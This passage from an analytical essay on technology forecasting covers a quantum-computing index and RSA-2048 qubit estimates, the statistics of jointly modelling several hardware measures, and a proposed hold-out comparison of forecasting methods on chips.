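where N is the number of physical qubits, p is their error rate, and q is the acceptable error rate for a logical qubit, set at 10^−18.

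The formula comes from the surface code, the leading error-correction scheme for superconducting qubits. A surface code of size d uses (2d − 1)² physical qubits and has a logical error rate of about √10 · p · (p / 0.01)^((d − 1)/2). A larger code makes the logical qubit more reliable only if p is below 1%. Setting the logical error rate equal to q and solving for d gives the index, which is undefined if p is above 1%.

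| Error rate per operation | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for an index of 4,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46,800 | 192 million |
| 0.1% | 3,969 | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 900 | 3.7 million |

This is a trade-off surface whose shape comes from the theory of error correction rather than a regression, which is an advantage when data are scarce. Sevilla and Riedel had both measures for only 40 machines, and just 12 of those had error rates low enough for the index to be defined. The relative value of the measures also changes along the surface. Cutting errors from 0.5% to 0.1% saves more qubits than cutting them from 0.1% to 0.01%.

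The index omits connectivity, meaning which qubits can interact directly. Sevilla and Riedel point out that a thousand separate pairs of excellent qubits would count as an excellent 2,000-qubit computer, although they couldn't run any useful program together. The index works only as long as nobody designs machines to exploit this omission.

### A correlation that the forecast ignored

Machines with more qubits tended to have higher error rates than others from the same date. Sevilla and Riedel tested this by regressing the logarithm of each measure on the date and comparing the residuals. Their estimates imply a correlation of about 0.36, and they were 98.8% confident that it was positive. Among superconducting machines alone, their confidence fell to 84.5%, so the trade-off may not be real for the type of machine they forecast.

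Sevilla and Riedel then left the correlation out. For superconducting machines, they took the record number of qubits and the record error rate in each year, fitted a separate exponential to each, and calculated the index from the two extrapolated records. The records could belong to different machines, which is the weakness of single-curve forecasts described earlier. They accepted this because they wanted an optimistic bound on progress. They also assumed that both exponentials would continue, though they doubted this for error rates because each further reduction may be harder to engineer.

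| Milestone | Index | 5% chance by | Median | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept fault tolerance | 1 | Early 2026 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | 4,100 | Mid-2039 | Early 2050 | Mid-2058 |

The abstract accordingly gives less than a 5% chance of the first milestone before 2026 and of the second before 2039. (The paper's conclusion gives 2024 for the first, contradicting the abstract and the main results.) Experts surveyed in 2019 were more optimistic about breaking RSA-2048. Of those who answered, 22.7% thought a machine that could do it was likely or highly likely by 2030, and half thought one was by 2035.

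The ranges come from bootstrapping, or repeating the forecast on random resamples of the 39 superconducting machines. A typical resample contained 11 record qubit counts and only 6 record error rates. Six points are very few for a 30-year extrapolation, and the ranges don't allow for a change in the trends. Using only data from 2014 onwards moved the early end of the RSA-2048 forecast much earlier.

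Sevilla and Riedel also ran a hold-out test, in which nine of ten later records fell inside their 90% ranges. Some of those ranges were so wide that the result is less impressive than it sounds. The 2019 range, based on data up to 2015, ran from 0.0000004 to 0.157, and the actual value was 0.0063.

### Did anyone reach the first milestone by 2025?

At the end of 2025, no superconducting machine had the nearly 4,000 physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1% that an index value of 1 requires. By this measure, the forecast was right to give less than a 5% chance of reaching that value before 2026.

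The answer is less clear if the first milestone is judged by its plain-language description. In December 2024, Google announced results from Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits. The logical error rate fell by about half each time researchers enlarged the surface code, from size 3 to 5 and then to 7. The largest version kept its information more than twice as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. Sevilla and Riedel had described the milestone as proof-of-concept error correction, which Willow demonstrated a year before their 5% date. However, Willow protected a stored qubit and did not run a fault-tolerant computation, and its logical qubit still failed about once in 700 correction cycles.

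The two verdicts differ because of q, the acceptable error rate. A q of 10^−18 suits a computation of about a trillion steps, but a much higher rate is acceptable for a first demonstration. With physical errors at 0.1%, a logical qubit takes 3,969 physical qubits if q is 10^−18 and 225 if q is one in a million. Sevilla and Riedel say the exact choice of q isn't very important, since the formula contains only its logarithm. But it matters a great deal for the first milestone, and a looser value would have given them a much earlier forecast.

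### How the RSA-2048 target moved

The second forecast's date is still more than a decade away, but one of its assumptions has already changed. The threshold of 4,100 comes from an algorithm that factors an n-bit number with 2(n + 2) logical qubits. In a note, Sevilla and Riedel mention a newer algorithm by Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå that needs about 50% more logical qubits but runs around a hundred times faster. Gidney and Ekerå estimated in 2019 that a machine with 20 million physical qubits and an error rate of 0.1% could break RSA-2048 in eight hours.

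In May 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million physical qubits running for less than a week, at the same error rate. The reduction came from better algorithms and better ways of storing and correcting logical qubits, and required no improvement in hardware.

A million qubits with a 0.1% error rate have an index of 252, one sixteenth of the threshold in the forecast. In the median forecast, the index grows from 1 to 4,100 in 20 years, doubling about every 1.7 years. A threshold 16 times lower would be reached four doublings sooner, which moves the median from 2050 to about 2043. The same calculation moves the 5% date from mid-2039 to around the start of 2035. These dates are rough because the index doesn't grow at a perfectly steady rate, but the forecast could be several years too late even if qubit counts and error rates follow their predicted curves exactly.

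Part of the change comes from using fewer qubits for longer, and the index doesn't include time. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. An attacker who needs the answer the same day gains much less from the new method than one who can wait.

The number of qubits required can also rise. Doubling an RSA key to 4,096 bits raises it to about 8,200 logical qubits under the older algorithm. On the median forecast, that delays a successful attack by only 1.7 years, so longer keys would not make up for the reduction that Gidney found. The fall from 20 million to one million qubits is a single change between two estimates, so a forecaster who treated the requirement as another measure with its own trend would have almost no information about the size or date of the next change.

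## Does knowing the other measures improve a forecast?

Modelling several measures together might make the central forecast for each one more accurate, better estimate the chance that hardware will meet several targets at once, and help check whether any single product can meet them all. One benefit doesn't imply the others. In the simplest case, joint modelling leaves every central forecast unchanged but raises the estimated chance of meeting two targets from 25% to 40%.

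### Why joint estimation often changes nothing

Suppose a forecaster fits one trend line to the logarithm of record speed and another to the logarithm of record bandwidth, over the same years. The two measures tend to be above their lines in the same years, perhaps because both benefit from better manufacturing. This seems useful, because if bandwidth was unusually high in one year, speed probably was too, and the forecaster could give that year's speed less weight.

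Econometricians call equations linked only by their errors seemingly unrelated regressions, a term Arnold Zellner coined in 1962. Generalized least squares fits all the equations at once, adjusting for the links between their errors. But the textbook chapter *Systems of Regression Equations* explains Zellner's observation that joint estimation gives the same coefficients as separate fits when every equation has the same explanatory variables. Trend lines meet this condition, since each contains only a constant and the date.

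Correcting speed for bandwidth's deviations from its fitted line doesn't change the line fitted to speed, because deviations from a fitted line sum to zero and have no trend of their own. For example, say bandwidth was 0.1 above its line in the first year, 0.2 below it in the second and 0.1 above it in the third. If speed shares half of each deviation, the corrections to speed are −0.05, +0.1 and −0.05. The slope of a line through three yearly points depends only on the first and last points, which both fall by 0.05, so the slope stays the same. The corrections also add up to zero, so the line doesn't move up or down.

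The result also covers the random walk with drift, where the only explanatory variable is a constant.

### When other measures help

The equivalence does not hold when records differ in length. Suppose speed has 10 yearly changes on record, bandwidth has 30, and their shocks have a correlation of 0.8. If bandwidth grew faster in the 10 shared years than in its full record, speed probably grew unusually fast in those years too, and the forecaster can lower speed's estimated drift. If the correlation is known, this adjustment multiplies the variance of speed's drift estimate by 1 − 0.8² · (1 − 10/30), or about 0.57.

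The forecast itself improves much less, because future shocks still cause much of the error. The typical error for speed falls by about 7% at five years and 11% at ten. The bandwidth forecast doesn't improve, because the speed record adds no years. *Unequal Numbers of Observations and Partial Efficiency Gain* likewise finds only a partial gain when the explanatory variables are identical but the records differ in length.

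Joint estimation also gives different answers if the forecaster imposes a restriction, such as a common growth rate. Pooling the records can improve the forecasts if the restriction is true, but makes them worse if it is false. For example, NVIDIA's 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth grew at continuous rates of about 0.48 and 0.20 a year. If the two records were equally long and equally volatile, the estimated common rate would be 0.34. If each measure kept growing at its own rate for ten years, the pooled forecasts would be about a quarter of the actual speed and four times the actual bandwidth.

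The correlation helps test such a restriction. With ten yearly changes and a volatility of 0.3 for each measure, the gap between 0.48 and 0.20 is 2.1 standard errors if the shocks are independent. If the shocks have a correlation of 0.8, the gap is 4.7 standard errors, because shared shocks cancel out of the difference.

Forecasting the measures together requires enough years of data to estimate the correlations. The usual joint estimator doesn't work when there are more equations than years. *Systems of Regression Equations* gives the example of 48 American states with 17 years of data, where the states have to be grouped into nine regions first.

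A measure that changes before the others could help more. A forecaster might add last year's growth in bandwidth to the equation for speed. If every equation includes last year's growth in every measure, the equations again share the same explanatory variables, and fitting each equation separately is enough. Any improvement then comes from the added variables, not from joint estimation. With eight measures, each equation has nine coefficients, so there are 72 to estimate, which is a lot for two decades of annual data.

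Zhang, McAdams and colleagues (2018), in *Technology Evolution Prediction Using Lotka–Volterra Equations*, linked airliners to their engines in a similar way. They borrowed equations that ecologists use for interacting species. Fitted to data from 1960 to 2010, the equation for airliners is

dy/dt = 0.303y − 0.557y² + 0.260yz,

where y is passenger capacity times speed times range, and z is engine thrust, each divided by its highest value in the data. The squared term slows growth as performance rises, and the last term speeds it up as thrust increases.

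To run a hold-out test, they refitted the model to data up to 1998 and predicted the performance of the Airbus A380 in 2005. The error was 5%, compared with 22% for an S-shaped curve and 122% for an exponential. Tsai and colleagues report that the same approach also predicted the height of concrete skyscrapers and the fuel efficiency of airliners more accurately than either kind of curve.

The A380 is only one aircraft, and the engine data may not be why the model did well. In the fitted equation, growth stops when y reaches 0.54 + 0.47z, so the model is an S-curve whose ceiling rises with thrust. Thrust grows at a nearly constant 3.5% a year, so an S-curve with a steadily rising ceiling might have done just as well without any engine data. Zhang and colleagues compared their model only with models that had a fixed ceiling or no ceiling.

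### The chance of meeting several targets

Correlation matters much more when a plan depends on several targets. If speed and bandwidth each have a 50% chance of reaching a target by a certain date, and the forecast errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π,

with the arcsine in radians. At a correlation of 0.8, this gives 0.25 + 0.927/6.283, or about 40%. For ambitious targets, the effect is proportionally larger:

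| Correlation of errors | Both succeed, 50% chance each | Both succeed, 10% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |

More targets widen the gap. Four targets with a 50% chance each have a 6% chance of all succeeding if they are independent, but 20% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

If two measures follow random walks and have equally long records, their forecast errors have the same correlation at every horizon. Future shocks are assumed to have this correlation, and the errors in the two estimated drifts have it too because they come from past shocks. A forecaster can therefore estimate it from past yearly changes, after subtracting each measure's drift. The estimate will be rough, since ten changes that give a correlation of 0.8 have a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. If each measure has a 50% chance of meeting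 its target, the chance that both do could be between 31% and 45%, compared with 25% if they were independent.

None of this shows whether one product can meet both targets. In the worked example of TFDEA, the separate curves forecast records of 40 for both compute and bandwidth in 2024, but a balanced chip on the forecast frontier reaches only 28 on each. A chip with 35 on both would be below both record forecasts but 25% beyond the frontier.

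A simulation can combine the correlation with the frontier. The forecaster repeatedly draws correlated growth for the measures, stretches the current frontier by those amounts, and counts how often the planned chip falls inside it. This gives a probability for the chip as a whole, but assumes that future designers will face the same trade-offs as today's.

### A forward test on electronic components

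M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether extra information about a market helps predict technical advances. They used 1,739,040 product records from the catalogues of DigiKey and Mouser, two distributors of electronic components, to track 204 capabilities. Each capability is a single measure for one type of product, such as the sampling rate of analogue-to-digital converters.

Each capability had a yearly level that only the best 1% of that year's new products exceeded, and its frontier was the best such level so far. A capability advanced if its frontier rose by more than 26% since the previous year with enough data. The task was to predict which capabilities would advance in a given year, using only earlier data.

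The basic model used four variables from the frontier's own history: its level, its recent growth, the recent change in the yearly top level and the time since the last advance. The larger model added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, including the number of products, turnover among leading manufacturers and movement of the typical product. Both were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of variables into a probability.

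M'Hamdi and Jeong compared the models on 19 test years, from 2005 to 2023, with 2,393 predictions and 262 advances. Their main score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with an advance above one without, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The twenty indicators lowered the AUC in 15 of the 19 years and by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.074.

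The biggest loss came in 2009, when the test contained only four advances and the AUC fell from 0.539 to 0.283. Leaving out 2009 and 2016, another bad year, shrinks the average loss to 0.024. A more flexible machine-learning model also did worse with the extra indicators.

The larger model's probabilities were also less reliable. When it gave a chance between 30% and 40%, its predictions averaged 34.6%, but only 10% of those cases had an advance, though there were only 40 of them. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (lower is better), rose from 0.0980 with the basic model to 0.1048. Forecasting a 10.9% chance for every capability each year, which was the overall frequency of advances, would have scored 0.0975. Nobody could have known that exact frequency beforehand, but the comparison suggests that even the basic model's probabilities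 were not very useful.

This is good evidence against adding every available indicator, but it is only a partial test of joint forecasting. Only two of the twenty indicators describe other capabilities of the same product type. One records whether any of those capabilities advanced in the previous year, and the other counts their advances over the previous three years. M'Hamdi and Jeong don't report a model with only these two added, so the other eighteen may be entirely responsible for the worse forecasts. Some of the early models were fitted to as few as 55 observations, and with so little data, extra variables can easily make forecasts worse.

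The test is also about when large jumps happen, but a hardware plan usually depends on performance levels several years ahead. Neither indicator describes a trade-off between measures in one product. A better test would add only these two indicators, then replace them with the actual growth of the other capabilities.

### Progress in steps

In a smaller set of 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong selected by hand, large advances were usually brief. They grouped consecutive years with an advance into episodes, and 49 of the 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the improvement in the logarithm on average, compared with a third under steady growth.

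These figures may make progress look more abrupt than it is. A gap in the data can compress several years of growth into one step, and the windows begin with a large gain by definition. Rare advances also tend to fall in isolated years by chance. In the larger set, about 11% of yearly observations had an advance, and if those had been scattered at random, roughly 89% of episodes would have lasted one year. The figures are still evidence against fast, steady growth, since a capability that improved by 30% every year would show up as one long episode.

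Performance that improves in steps is hard to forecast with either a smooth curve or a smooth frontier. Suppose one new chip comes out each year, always at the same price and power draw. New chips have a speed of 1 from 2020 to 2023, 4 from 2024 to 2027, and 16 from 2028. Speed quadruples every four years, an average of 41% a year. A forecaster wants to know when it will reach 16.

| Data up to | Growth per year, single curve | Forecast date | Growth per year, TFDEA | Forecast date |
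|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0% | Never | No rate | None |
| 2024 | 41% | 2028 | 125% | 2025.7 |
| 2027, latest effective dates | 22% | 2034 | 30% | 2032.2 |

The single curve is right in 2024 only because its record happens to run from the start of one step to the start of the next. TFDEA is wrong that year because it averages the rates of individual chips. The 2023 chip falls behind by a factor of four in one year, while the 2020 chip takes four years to fall behind by the same factor. By 2027, four identical chips share the frontier. Using their earliest effective dates instead of the latest moves the forecast earlier, to 2025.7, which has already passed.

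A longer record with many steps would make both methods less sensitive to the cut-off. But even a perfect estimate of average growth helps little in predicting the next year's gain. In this example, the curve predicts a 41% gain every year, while the actual gain is zero in three years out of four and 300% in the other.

The Step And Wait model in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) predicts how long performance will stay flat and how large the next jump will be. It assumes that the typical waits and jumps of different technologies come from common distributions. The forecast for a technology with few past jumps is therefore close to the average for the others, adjusted for factors such as the number of competing technologies. The technology's own history counts for more as jumps accumulate. The common distributions are a shared restriction,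 so Zellner's equivalence doesn't apply.

Sood and colleagues tested the model on 25 technologies from six markets, including computer memory, monitors and printers, by holding out the last five years of data for each. It predicted better than exponential and S-shaped curves. To make the comparison fairer, they also built versions of those curves that pooled information across technologies. The result is a good reason to consider modeling progress as steps, and it shows one way that records of other technologies can help forecast one with a short record. But each technology had only one measure, so the test can't show whether a jump in memory bandwidth helps predict a jump in speed.

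### A fair comparison on chips

The most useful missing test would compare TFDEA, regression and separate curves on the same chips with the same cut-off dates. None of the 25 hold-out studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed ran TFDEA on chips. One included processors but extrapolated only their transistor counts.

The 102 NVIDIA models that Del Sozzo and colleagues compiled would be a reasonable start, with AMD's chips added so that one company's priorities don't define the frontier. A forecaster could set cut-offs every two years from 2013 to 2021 and predict the following four years each time. All three methods would need the same measures, and each would answer the same two questions:

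| Method | When will a chip with these specifications appear? | How fast will a chip with a given bandwidth and power draw be in four years? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate curves | The latest of the dates on which the curves reach each specification | The speed curve's value, whatever the bandwidth and power |
| Regression | The date from the fitted equation | The equation solved for speed |
| TFDEA | The date on which the frontier reaches the chip | The speed on the frontier after moving it forward |

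The date question should include only chips that were on the frontier when they came out, since a mediocre chip can appear years after its specifications became possible. All three methods have to use the same definition of that frontier. The forecaster should choose the measures, the form of the regression and TFDEA's rule for ties before looking at the later chips. Chips for which TFDEA has no solution should stay in the results as failures, because leaving them out would make the method look better than it is.

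Farmer and Lafond offered their random walk as a simple benchmark for other forecasting methods, and it would work well for the separate curves. It also gives ranges, so the test could score probabilities as well as central forecasts. For example, each method could give the chance that a chip with certain specifications will be on sale within four years. The specifications tested should include combinations that nobody managed to build, because otherwise the scores would not penalize a method for overestimating what designers can combine.

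The forecaster could run each method twice, once with all the measures and once with speed alone, to see how much the other measures improve the forecast. Otherwise, TFDEA might beat separate curves only because it better estimates the general pace of progress, as in the fighter-jet test.

Comparing the two methods also requires enough chips. In that test, the difference between their absolute errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 years. If the difference varies as much among other chips, detecting a one-year difference in average accuracy with 80% probability would take about 40 independent chips. Chips of one generation share a manufacturing process and often a memory type, so 40 chips from five generations would provide much less evidence than 40 independent ones. The forecaster should therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole generations instead of individual chips.
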